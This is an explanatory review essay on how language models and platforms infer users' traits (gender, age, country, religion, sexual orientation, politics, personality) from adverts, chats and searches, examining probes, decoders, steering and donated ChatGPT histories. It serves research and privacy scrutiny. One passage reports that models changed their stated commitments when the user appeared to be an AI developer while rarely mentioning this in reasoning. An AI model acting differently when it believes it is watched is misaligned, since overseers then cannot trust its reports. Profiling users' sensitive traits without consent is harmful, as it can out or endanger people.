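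In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outsider could learn about people from the adverts Facebook showed them. They used more than 435,000 adverts shown to 891 Australian volunteers. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, described each advert, guessed the user's traits from each browsing session, then combined its notes from all the sessions into one profile. The guesses beat estimates based on census data and were at least as good as those of human judges, at less than a two-hundredth of the cost.

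A browser extension such as an ad blocker or coupon finder could collect the same adverts, since it already has permission to read the page. The study covered age, gender, income, education, employment and party preference. Only party preference is among the categories that Meta had removed, so the study does not show whether adverts also reveal sexual orientation.

### Outing, and being taken for something else

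A correct guess can out someone, revealing their sexual orientation or gender identity without their consent. The University of Newcastle's *‘Outed’ by the algorithm* (2026) describes interviews with 20 LGBTQ+ adults in Australia, several of whom said that the algorithm "knew" they were queer before they did. TikTok had filled their feeds with LGBTQ+ videos after they liked a few, followed a creator or lingered on a post. Some found this validating and others found it frightening, especially when the videos appeared on a bus or in a café where other people could see the screen.

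The people interviewed for Out's *The first one to know you're gay?* (2026) protected themselves by using privacy settings and multiple accounts, or by looking at posts without ever posting. One 25-year-old lesbian explored her identity through a profile without her name on it. These precautions hide a person from other users, but the platform can still record what the account watches.

The interviews are good evidence that this kind of outing happens and can hurt, but they don't show that the algorithm is accurate. Everyone interviewed was LGBTQ+, so the study could not count straight people whose feeds filled with the same videos. Those people would also have little reason to write an essay about it. Heggestad's *Coming Out through Algorithms* criticises the popular essays on this theme for focusing on the technology and neglecting everything else involved.

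An assistant can reveal a user's sexual orientation without stating it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, models with notes about a user's private life answered routine messages on the user's behalf, such as one from a travel coordinator. A second model then read each reply and tried to guess the sensitive trait. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the trait. Even so, in about 25% of cases, after subtracting lucky guesses, at least one of five replies let the second model name it within three guesses. In one example, a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a hotel fridge for medical supplies suggests diabetes. A request for one double bed for two men could similarly reveal sexual orientation. The EU's highest court has accepted that even a spouse's name can reveal it.

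Wrong guesses also cause harm. Zaman and Garimella describe how models expose people who fit their assumptions and misdescribe those who don't. If a gay man has tastes that the model associates with straight men, an assistant may keep assuming he has a girlfriend. That is tiresome, and it may matter more if he wants advice on coming out.

A straight man whom a system labels gay can face the same dangers as a gay man. Kosinski and colleagues warned that a prediction, even a wrong one, could threaten someone's "well-being, freedom, or even life". They gave the example of a US retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. Vouchers for maternity clothes could have tragic consequences for an unmarried woman whose family would not accept a pregnancy, whether or not she was pregnant. If the police in a country that punishes gay men used the classifier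 with the halfway cut-off, they would suspect 230 of every 1,000 men, 190 of whom would be straight.

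## Experiments with constructed conversations

A chatbot's guesses about its user are harder to check than a classifier's labels, because they exist only in the network's activations and may not show in the chatbot's replies. Real conversations also contain so many clues that it is hard to tell which one led to a guess. Several groups of researchers have therefore written conversations themselves. If two invented users ask the same questions, except that one mentions miso soup where the other mentions bread, any difference in the chatbot's guesses about them must come from the change of food.

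### Reading the user model

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. At any one layer of the network and point in the text, the activations are a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. For each group *g*, such as "female" or "male", the probe learns a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, and calculates a score:

score(*g*) = *w*<sub>g</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>g</sub>

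The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The group with the highest score is the probe's reading.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes like this on LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. For training data, they had language models write conversations in which the user had particular traits. Viegas (2024), a member of the team, reported in a talk that the probes distinguished upper-class from lower-class users with 97% accuracy.

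A dashboard used the probes to show people how the model had classified them and let them change the classification. In a study with 19 participants, the probes' readings were correct 78% of the time after six turns of conversation. They were correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though the sample is too small to put much weight on the gap. Both figures are below 78%, presumably because they include earlier turns.

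A probe can be accurate without having found a user model. In the same talk, Viegas gives the example of someone who types "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", whom the probe labels wealthy. The probe may have detected a representation of a wealthy user, or only of words related to wealth. Researchers can test this by steering, which means changing the activations and seeing whether the replies change too.

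Researchers can use surprisal to measure what a model infers about a user without an extra classifier. They add an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the race of this user is", and look up the probability *p* that the model gives to each possible next word. Surprisal is −log *p*, so the group with the lowest surprisal is the one the model treats as most likely. Some group always has the lowest surprisal, even when the model has almost no evidence about the user. A probe can avoid this problem if it has a "no information" class.

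### Stereotyped topics against stated identities

The invented users in Chen and colleagues' training data mostly revealed their traits through stereotypes. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Prompts* that this makes it impossible to isolate how stereotypes affect the user model. They used templates to control what each user said. After an introduction, the user asks for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. The researchers collected 404 items, such as miso soup (stereotypically Asian), beer (male) and going to the mall (adolescent), and combined them into 14,000 conversations of four types.

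| What the user states | Topics | Conversations | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Neutral | 250 | What the model assumes without evidence |
| Nothing | Stereotypical of one group | 3,000 | Whether topics alone lead to a guess |
| Their own group | Neutral | 3,250 | Whether the model retains what the user disclosed |
| Their own group | Stereotypical of another group | 7,500 | Whether topics override what the user disclosed |

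The experiments used three small open models: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 7B. The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, some of which stated a trait, so the probes did not learn to associate miso soup with any trait.

The models mostly retained what users had disclosed. After six rounds on neutral topics, Llama's probe still identified the group the user had stated over 90% of the time for every attribute, while the accuracy of OLMo's probe had fallen to 67% for age.

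When users disclosed nothing, stereotyped topics had a large effect on some models. Gemma's probe classified users as Asian in 98.8% of cases with stereotypically Asian topics, compared with 7.4% with neutral topics. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. The effects were also significant for teenagers, women, men and Hispanic people, among others.

When the user asked "What is my race?" or a similar direct question, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect questions revealed more of their guesses. After a conversation on stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote a story about the user attending a festival "from my culture", with Korean street food and K-pop. Someone who tested the models only with direct questions would have concluded that they made no such guesses.

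The invented users have no real race to compare with Gemma's guesses, so its 98.8% is not an error rate. The guess may even be reasonable. Suppose 6% of users are Asian, and each of the six topics is three times as likely to come from an Asian user as from anyone else. If the topics are independent, the probability that the user is Asian is about 98% by Bayes' rule. If each topic is only one and a half times as likely, the probability is about 42%, and labelling the user Asian would be a stereotype error. Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't measure these ratios. They argue that a model should stay neutral in either case, which is a claim about how it should behave, not about whether its guess is accurate.

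The conversations in which users had stated their group are stronger evidence against the models. If a man says he is a man and then asks about clothes design, a model that switches to "female" is wrong. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time in such conversations. Gemma's probe did worse. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, it gave the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of cases and the stated one in only 24% to 39%. Gemma's answers were also affected, as the share of answers to indirect questions that mentioned the stereotyped gender rose by 8 to 26 percentage points, depending on the pair of genders.

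On neutral topics, the probe results for Gemma and Llama drifted towards classifying the user as a child. This odd result is a reason for some caution about the probes. The templated questions may be so simple that they sound like a child's, or the probe may have been responding to something other than the user's age.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the user model by steering. They multiplied the probe's weights for the desired group by a factor *N* and added the result to the activations:

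new *h* = *h* + *N* × *w*<sub>g</sub>

Steering towards the group the user had stated worked well. By the end of the conversation, that group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in every case. When *N* was too large, however, the answer broke down until it consisted only of the group's name.

Steering the model towards "no information" mostly failed for users who had not stated a trait. Its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group more often than before steering. The probe had learned "no information" from greetings that contained no trait, so steering in that direction may not remove the associations formed over six rounds of conversation about miso soup. This is a problem for developers because users who have disclosed nothing most need the model to make no assumptions.

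### Decoders that put activations into words

Researchers have to train a separate probe for each trait, and each probe can output only the labels they chose. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a more flexible tool, called a decoder, at Transluce, an AI research lab. The decoder is a copy of the language model that takes the original's activations and a question in plain English, such as which nationality the model has inferred for the user.

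Choi and colleagues also changed what counts as a correct reading. A language model's beliefs about a user can be wrong, and a probe trained on people's true traits may find information that the model never uses. They therefore compared the decoder's readings with the assumptions in the model's later answers, which they call its "revealed belief". If someone asks where to renew a driving licence and the model suggests an office in Tokyo, it has assumed that they live in Japan. To train the decoder, they wrote descriptions of users covering 80 attributes and kept up to 109,000 examples in which the model's answer reflected the description. The decoder received activations only from the user's question, so it could not read the description directly.

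The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey about themselves. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder gave the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at its intended task, reading the model's assumption, than at guessing the user's actual gender. The 61% is also a reason for caution about Gemma's 98.8%, because when real people choose their own topics, a small model's activations may predict their gender only slightly better than chance.

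The larger Llama 3.1 70B revealed much less. The decoder identified the user's gender correctly 47% of the time, compared with 26% when the model was asked directly in an open question and 6% in a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. But 47% is also weak, since always answering "female" would do about as well if half the users were women.

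Revealed beliefs can also mislead, because the question can create the assumption. When asked to write a story about the user, Llama nearly always made the character female, whatever the conversation had been about. The researchers found only two requests that worked for gender with the 8B model, one for an obituary and one for the summary box of a Wikipedia biography. They found none for the 70B model or for any other trait in the real conversations.

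Steering gave better evidence that the decoder detects information the model uses. Choi and colleagues identified 14 neurons that influenced whether Llama 8B treated a user as French, and increased their activation. The model's answers shifted towards France and so did the decoder's readings, although the decoder had not been trained on activations altered in this way. In a follow-up, *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. These decoders could also reveal attributes the user had not stated.

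These decoders still need training examples with known answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, avoided the need for them by training two models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, and they recovered 60% to 80% of the variation. The descriptions included users' gender and occupation when the context implied them.

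The method also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was really a native Russian speaker. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They traced the behaviour to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

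The Russian replies show that a leading model can make a false guess about a user and that the guess can change what the model does. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when a specific claim was false. A description that mentions a user's occupation is therefore a lead to check by other means.

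### Guesses from neutral questions

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested what models guess about a person when there is almost no evidence. They gave 18 models 212 questions about education, finance, healthcare, hospitality, media and technology, after removing any with names, pronouns or cultural references. The models had to guess five attributes of the person asking, with two options for each: male or female, Black or White, low or high income, urban or rural, and low or high education.

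One question was "What should I know before going on a cruise?" In the paper's example, the model inferred that the person asking was a White, high-income, urban, highly educated woman. Its reasons were that women plan their holidays in advance, White people take more cruises, cruises cost money, ports are near cities, and educated people look things up.

The main measure was the response rate, the share of questions for which a model chose an option instead of abstaining. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 had response rates near 100% for every attribute, while GPT-5 abstained almost every time. Larger models did not consistently abstain more often. Some models' response rates varied by attribute. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, guessed education for more than 95% of questions but seldom guessed race or gender.

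The models mostly defaulted to the majority group. Nearly all their guesses were White for race and urban for location. Most models also guessed male much more often than female. They often gave no reason for "male", or called it statistically common, but justified "female" by mentioning empathy, caring or planning. Several models made guesses that they described as speculative.

Panda and colleagues' prompt told the model to look for clues and choose the best option, and the options did not include "unknown", so a model that answered "male" was following instructions. The high response rates therefore measure how often models guess when asked, not whether they infer a user's race when someone asks about a cruise. The forced choice also makes some of the defaults look worse than they are. If a user is American and has to be either Black or White, White is the more likely answer, though the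 default to "high income" is harder to defend.

A second version of the prompt, which told models not to rely on stereotypes and to answer "Unknown" if there were no clear clues, strengthens the objection. Guesses about gender and race almost disappeared, and most of the remaining guesses were of high education. Claude 3.5 Haiku still guessed more than the other models. Most of the models could evidently abstain when the prompt allowed it, so developers who use a model to profile users could prevent many baseless guesses by adding a sentence or two to the prompt.

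Panda and colleagues also tried to show that the guesses affect ordinary answers. They compared a model's normal answer to each question with its answers when told that the user was a man or a woman. They expected the normal answer to be closer to the answer for the gender the model had guessed, and they report this result for all three models they tested. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average distance was 0.93 from the answer for the guessed gender and 0.96 from the other.

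This result is hard to trust. A distance above 0.9 would normally mean that two texts have almost nothing in common, yet these were answers to the same question. The numbers look more like similarity scores, which would reverse the result. Even if they are distances, the topic of the question could explain both the guess and the style of the answer. A question about software might lead separately to a technical answer and a guess of "male".

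### Whether the guess changes the answer

*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) provides better evidence from film recommendations. The study used pairs of conversations that differed only in small cues, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa or a piece of teenage slang. Each conversation ended with the same request for five films. The study tested five open models with nine kinds of cue and 50 pairs for each.

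Cues significantly changed the recommendations in four to seven of the nine conditions, depending on the model. Cues associated with Black users and with children affected all five models, while cues associated with White users affected none. The models may already assume that a user is White, in which case these cues would not change their recommendations. The White cues may also have been weaker.

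Larger changes in the activations were associated with larger changes in the recommendations, with correlations of up to 0.87. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, such as race and age, their combined effect on the film recommendations was 28% to 38% smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

Yan and colleagues also suppressed the effect by removing the part of the activations that pointed in the direction of the cue. Unlike steering towards "no information", this worked, possibly because they had found the direction by comparing conversations with and without the cue. The method worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, which sometimes made the recommendations more stereotyped. Whether they could remove one cue and leave another intact depended heavily on the model and the trait.

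Other evidence suggests that models' activations don't represent traits independently. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B from one trait to another. Its multiple-choice answers about the target trait changed 78% of the time, but its answers about other traits also changed 37% of the time. A tool that corrected a model's guess about a user's gender might therefore also change its guess about their income.

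Recommending different films to different users doesn't necessarily make the recommendations worse, and personalisation can help. In an example from Choi and colleagues, someone who has mentioned the Eiffel Tower asks about the dollar and gets the exchange rate against the euro. There is less evidence on whether a model's guess about a user lowers the quality of its answers, and much of it comes from users who state their traits. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described someone with less education, weaker English or origins outside the United States. The right answer to a science question doesn't depend on who asks it, so this is a clear loss of quality. But the biographies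 stated the traits, and a model may react less strongly to a trait it has only guessed.

Experiments with dialect come closer to testing inference, because the user never states a race. According to *Safer for Whom?* (2026), African American English leads models to judge the speaker less favourably, but evidence is mixed on how reliably models read subtle signals of identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared first names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels, and found that the conclusions varied with the cue. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) found that very explicit cues produce more bias than implicit ones, so experiments that tell a model who the user is may overstate the bias that occurs when it has to guess.

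Some effects are mostly cosmetic. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), models answered programming questions in prompts that contained demographic cues about the user. Greetings that reflected those cues appeared in 65% of answers but only 19% of the models' written reasoning, while references to nationality appeared in 30% of the reasoning and 9% of the answers. Reading only the answers or only the reasoning would therefore miss much of the cues' influence.

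Newer models may show even less in their reasoning. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models from six families who the user was and compared their behaviour. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, 22 of the 24 expressed less confidence that they would act as they had just said, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. Yet the latest Claude and GPT models mentioned the user's identity in less than 3% of their reasoning. The experiment covers recent commercial models, which most probe studies can't test because probes need access to activations. However, it tests whether models recognise a famous name, and a model that does so may not infer anything from an indirect clue such as a taste for miso soup.

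### From invented users to real ones

Probes that work on invented users may fail on real conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on prompts that began with explicit cues about the user, in the style of Neplenbroek and colleagues. On similar prompts, the probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99, averaged equally over the groups. On real conversations, their scores fell to between 0.39 and 0.43, while probes trained on real conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72.

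Part of that drop may come from the scoring. For the real conversations, the scoring treated the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user as correct. Those questions had no "unknown" option, so the model had to choose even when a conversation contained no clues. Some of the 13 attributes, such as how much the user trusts AI, are also hard to determine. Even so, a drop this large suggests that a model may represent a trait differently when the user states it than when the user only hints at it.

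On average across the test conversations in the same study, all three models represented the user as male, European, middle-income and apolitical, though with low confidence. Holmov and colleagues think the mix of conversations probably shaped this result, so it may partly describe the people who use chatbots.

Constructed conversations can show that a topic causes a guess, but not how often models misread real users. Few people spend six consecutive rounds on things stereotypical of another group, as Neplenbroek and colleagues' invented users did. The stereotypes are also largely American, and might have a weaker or different effect for users in other countries. The error rate in real use depends on how common such clashes between user and topic are, which can only be measured from real chat histories. Assuming Llama misreads a user's gender in 38.6% of conversations with such a clash and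 in none of the others, it would misread gender in fewer than 1% of real conversations if 2% of them had a clash, and in nearly 8% if 20% did.

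## Tests on real chat histories: religion, gender, age and personality

Zaman and Garimella collected donated ChatGPT histories and had each donor fill in a survey about themselves, so a model's guesses can be checked directly against the donors' own answers. The histories run from each person's first use of ChatGPT to February 2026. Llama-3.3-70B read only what the users had typed, with explicit statements of identity filtered out, and wrote two or three sentences of reasoning before each guess. It had to choose gender from two options and age from four brackets, but could name any country.

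Of the 1,057 donors, 456 live in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. About 77% are under 35. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Zaman and Garimella expect such a group to be younger, more fluent in English and more technical than most people in those countries, and suspect that this makes them easier to profile.

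The table shows the weighted F1 for each attribute, the score from always guessing the most common answer, and the score in the first version of the paper.

| Attribute | Always the commonest answer | Model, first version | Model, revised version (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.51 |

The model inferred country well, gender moderately well and age poorly. It identified the gender of roughly 76% of the donors correctly, compared with 66% for always answering "male".

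The country score should be compared with a tougher baseline, because Brazilians can be identified by their Portuguese. If all the Brazilians and nobody else wrote in Portuguese, a program that answered "Brazil" for anyone writing in Portuguese and "India" for everyone else would score 0.49. The model scored 0.86. Even if it placed every Brazilian correctly, it must have averaged at least 0.82 on the other three countries to reach that score.

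Zaman and Garimella attribute most of the correct guesses to direct clues, some of which nearly disclose the answer. Their examples include currencies and preparation for the JEE, an Indian engineering entrance exam that few people outside India have reason to study for.

### Why the first version's scores were so high

The first version gave the model up to twenty attempts at each person. It guessed from the first 5% of the user's messages, then from the first 10%, and so on up to the whole history. As soon as a guess matched the person's survey answer, the researchers stopped and recorded it as the result. Someone profiling a stranger would have no survey answer to check against, so they would not know when to stop.

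A program that ignored the messages and guessed gender at random each time would almost never fail such a test, because the chance of twenty wrong guesses in a row is about one in a million. With four age brackets, it would fail about three times in a thousand. The scores rose by less than this because the model's guesses were not random, and extra attempts don't help when a model keeps repeating the same answer. But the extra attempts probably explain most of the difference between the two versions. The country score hardly changed, perhaps because a language or a local exam is enough to identify the country at the first attempt.

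The rule could make a large difference, as the results for users aged 45 or over show. The model identified 36% of them (about 21 of 59) in the first version and none in the revised version.

The first version also reported that the model could identify the median user from the first 5% of their history. For gender, a program that always answers "male" would match this result, since about two thirds of the donors are men.

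### Stereotypes in the model's stated reasons

One researcher read 600 of the model's explanations, 200 each for age, gender and country, and found four recurring stereotypes. The researchers then counted words that suggested these stereotypes, such as "male-dominated" and "Western-style", across all the explanations.

| What the explanation cites | Where it pushes the guess | Mark on the errors |
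|---|---|---|
| Programming, Linux, finance, cybersecurity | Male | The model took 165 of 360 women for men |
| Advanced technical skill | US or UK | The model placed some Nigerian and Pakistani users there |
| Fluent English without local slang or currency | US | The same errors, along with some Indian users |
| Modern software, job applications, short messages | Aged 25 to 34 | The model identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over |

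When the model mistook a woman for a man, its explanation nearly always cited technical topics. It also guessed that older people were young when they discussed 3D animation or architecture software, and it made the same mistake with older professionals who wanted help with a CV.

These explanations are weak evidence of what caused the guesses because, as Zaman and Garimella acknowledge, the reason a language model gives for an answer can differ from what produced it. The word counts are also hard to interpret, since a model that had correctly identified a male programmer would probably cite programming too. A better test would compare women who ask about code with women who don't, or change only the topic of a conversation. The constructed conversations described earlier did the second, and changing the topic shifted some models' guesses.

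The uneven errors do not prove stereotyping either, because even sound guesses can be wrong more often about people in a smaller group, as in the invented town. The group has 697 men and 360 women, so someone who reasoned perfectly would answer "female" only on evidence about twice as likely to appear in a woman's history as in a man's. Many women's histories may contain nothing that strong. Guessing that a user is older would take even stronger evidence, since there are about seven donors aged 25 to 34 for each one aged 45 or over.

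But the model had no information about the group's make-up, so it can't have reached its answers in quite this way. It also answered "male" when a conversation was short or generic, which looks more like defaulting to the majority label than an assumption about programmers. The prompt may have encouraged this. Its first version ended its sample answer, about a user who discussed being a father, with the label "Male". It also gave the model no way to abstain.

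The 165 errors probably have several causes, including too strong a link between men and technology, a tendency to answer "male" when in doubt, and histories from which nobody could have inferred the user's gender correctly. The study does not separate these causes, but a developer would need to know them to fix the problem. For example, correcting the link between men and technology would not help a woman who had only asked for a few recipes.

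### Where the misplaced users went

The two stereotypes about country suggest that the model mistakes technically skilled people from poorer countries for Americans or Britons. It made about 200 errors on country, and 113 of them named the US or the UK.

Many of the remaining errors were wrong guesses of "India". The model's precision for India implies that it made about 59 of these. The people it misclassified must have come from the other three countries, and most were probably Pakistani, since the first version of the paper describes the model as confusing Pakistan with India. That leaves fewer than 30 errors for every other country.

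When the model mistakes a Pakistani for an Indian, it is choosing the larger of two neighbouring countries that share a good deal of food, film and vocabulary, not Westernising the person. Without other evidence, guessing India would be sensible, because it has several times as many people as Pakistan.

Guessing "US" for someone who writes fluent English and mentions nothing local may also be sensible, though Zaman and Garimella treat it as a stereotype. ChatGPT has a great many American users, and the model had not been told that every donor came from one of four other countries. Every "US" guess was bound to be wrong in this group. Some such guesses would have been right among ChatGPT's users as a whole, so the study can't establish how often the model makes this mistake in general.

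The explanations that cited "Western-style education" are harder to excuse. If the model treats Nigerians as unlikely to know much about cybersecurity, it will keep misplacing Nigerian engineers even after someone gives it the correct base rates.

### Religion in chats and in searches

Religion is the most sensitive trait the study tested. The researchers asked 212 Indian donors about their religion. These donors had also shared their Google searches, YouTube searches and a list of the videos they had watched. The model had to choose from Hindu, Muslim, Christian and other.

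From the ChatGPT histories, the model's weighted F1 for religion was 0.71. That sounds respectable, but the paper gives no majority baseline for religion, and most Indians are Hindu. Suppose that 80% of the 212 donors are Hindu. This figure is an assumption, though it is close to the share in India as a whole. A program that answered "Hindu" every time would then score as follows:

F1 for Hindus = 2 × 0.80 × 1 / (0.80 + 1) = 0.89

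F1 for everyone else = 0

weighted F1 = 0.80 × 0.89 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.71

The program would match the model without reading a word. The result depends heavily on the assumed share.

| Assumed share of Hindus | Weighted F1 for always answering "Hindu" |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.85 |

If 70% of the donors are Hindu, the model learned something about religion from the chats, but if 90% are, its labels were less accurate than labeling every donor Hindu would have been.

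A model could also match the baseline and still infer religion from the chats. Suppose the group consists of 170 Hindus and 42 Muslims. The program that always answers "Hindu" would score 0.71, and so would a model that correctly identified 30 of the Muslims but also labelled 55 Hindus as Muslim. The second model would be much more dangerous. It would find most of the Muslims, and most of the people it labelled Muslim would be Hindus. Judging the risk to Indian Muslims therefore requires the precision and recall for each religion, which the weighted F1 doesn't include.

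The YouTube searches gave a higher score of 0.83. Always answering "Hindu" would score that high only if at least 88% of the group were Hindu, so the searches probably did reveal some people's religion. Much of the signal came from devotional queries, and looking up the same hymn every morning is strong evidence of a person's religion.

People probably use the two services for different things, such as YouTube for hymns and ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets. The chats might be more revealing in a group that often asks a chatbot for religious advice.

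In the first version of the paper, ChatGPT histories gave the best scores for age, education and voting, while Google searches were best for income. The two kinds of search tied for first on gender. Zaman and Garimella suggest that people reveal their education and politics in long discussions, and their religion and income in short, repeated searches. The scores come from the method that allowed twenty attempts, so the ranking is more useful than the scores themselves.

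The first version also reports that, among the 212 Indians, the model identified 12 of the 18 people aged 45 or over from their YouTube searches, but only three from their chats. It identified 34 of the 38 women from their YouTube searches and 21 from their chats. The extra attempts inflated both sets of figures. Still, the model could evidently recognise an older person or a woman when the data contained better clues, so a fixed belief about who uses computers can't explain all its failures with the chats.

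### What the disclosure counts include

The finding that 34.5% of the messages contained personal information also needs careful reading. The researchers had the model flag every message that fitted one of twenty categories from an earlier study of donated chats.

For this task, the model was prompted to treat every question as an implicit disclosure and to assume that it was about the user unless the user clearly indicated otherwise. A caterer who asks about halal recipes may therefore count as having disclosed a religion, and a mother who asks about her gay son may add to the count for sexual orientation.

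The categories therefore include both traits that users disclosed and traits inferred from their messages. Religion accounts for 3.0% of the flagged messages (about 12,800) and political views for 1.5% (about 6,400). These figures are better read as counts of messages that touch on religion or politics than of people stating their beliefs.

The counts are more useful for comparing topics across countries, since the same rule applied everywhere. Mood and state of mind made up 16.9% of the flagged messages in Brazil but 5.1% in Nigeria, where location was the largest category. Religion was most common in India, at 4.1%. Zaman and Garimella do not explain these differences, which could reflect culture or who signed up in each country.

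Half of the donors had a message flagged within the first 14% of their history. The rate of flagged messages, averaged over the donors, stayed roughly constant from the first conversations to the last. People do not seem to become more guarded with experience, although a steady average could hide some who become more careful and others who become less so.

### Personality

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, studied the "Big Five" personality traits (agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability, extraversion and openness). They collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also took a standard personality test. They trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, to sort people into three classes for each trait, rather than asking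 a large model to guess.

The abstract reports that accuracy for extraversion was 44% better than the baseline in chats about relationships and personal reflection. This is a relative gain, so if the baseline was a random choice among three classes, which is right 33% of the time, the accuracy was 48%. If the baseline was higher, so was the accuracy, but it can't have been above the study's best result, which Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, gives as 61%. So even in the chats where it did well, the model was wrong about extraversion somewhere between 39% and 52% of the time.

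The model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability, according to Desmarais, and had trouble with conscientiousness. Longer chat histories improved its guesses. It beat chance only for some combinations of trait and topic, and a study that tests many combinations will find a few good results partly by luck. Cögendez and colleagues consider the risk to any one person fairly small and worry more about someone using such guesses to aim propaganda at very large numbers of people, which seems right given the model's accuracy.

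What people talk about may reveal more than how they behave in a chat. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) compared people's Big Five scores with simple measures of their behaviour, such as how many questions they asked, how often they followed up and how long they stayed. None of the links was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Extraverts tended to write slightly longer messages, but that could easily have been chance. A company that kept only the length and timing of conversations would probably learn little about its users' personalities.

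How accurately a model infers personality also depends on whether it steers the conversation towards the subject. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) found that GPT-4's guesses had a correlation of about 0.44 with people's test scores when it did this, and about 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. Squaring these figures shows that the guesses accounted for about 19% of the variation in scores in the first case and just over 1% in the second. A model can infer almost nothing about whether someone is an extravert from an ordinary request for help with a cover letter, and most chat logs are full of such requests.

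Narrower traits may show up more clearly in chat histories. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues compared survey answers from 168 people with 19,930 of their messages and found that attachment anxiety, roughly a fear of being abandoned, was associated with particular patterns of use. This association is an average across the group, so it does not show that anyone could identify anxious users from their logs. Showing that would require a separate test on people the researchers had not already studied.

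### Political alignment

The best evidence on politics comes from public posts. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether Americans were Republicans or Democrats. The first set was 3,511 people who had debated on Debate.org and stated their party on their profiles. The second was about 2,000 Reddit users, whom the researchers labelled according to whether they had popular comments in a conservative forum or a Democratic one. The models did not see the comments from those two forums.

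Both sets were split almost evenly between the parties, so guessing at random would score an F1 of about 0.5. From a single text, GPT-4o did not do much better, scoring 0.65 on Debate.org and 0.62 on Reddit. Lee and colleagues then combined the model's most confident predictions for each user by vote. Using only posts outside the "Politics" category, they raised the score to 0.69 for the debaters and 0.80 for the Reddit users. Bayes' rule predicts that combining weak clues in this way will improve a guess. There were about 23 texts for each Reddit user and only six for each debater, which may be one reason the Reddit score rose more.

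Posts outside the politics category could still be political. The health debates included arguments about abortion, and the economics debates included some about tax. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.74 from posts about religion, almost as high as the 0.75 it scored from posts about politics. It did worse with posts about sport, music, fashion and films. The models still did well when the researchers removed posts that a classifier had marked as political.

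Some of the useful words had no obvious connection with politics. On Reddit, GPT-4o was more confident about texts that mentioned Tesla or Taylor Swift. Other useful words, such as "abortion" on Debate.org, were about equally common among supporters of both parties, so the model must have used what people said about abortion, not just that they mentioned it. A chatbot user who asks only where the nearest clinic is gives the model much less evidence.

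GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where its confidence was lowest, but scored above 0.8 where its confidence was highest. A system could therefore avoid many of its mistakes by abstaining when its confidence is low. Lee and colleagues' prompt did not allow this because it required the model to name a party every time.

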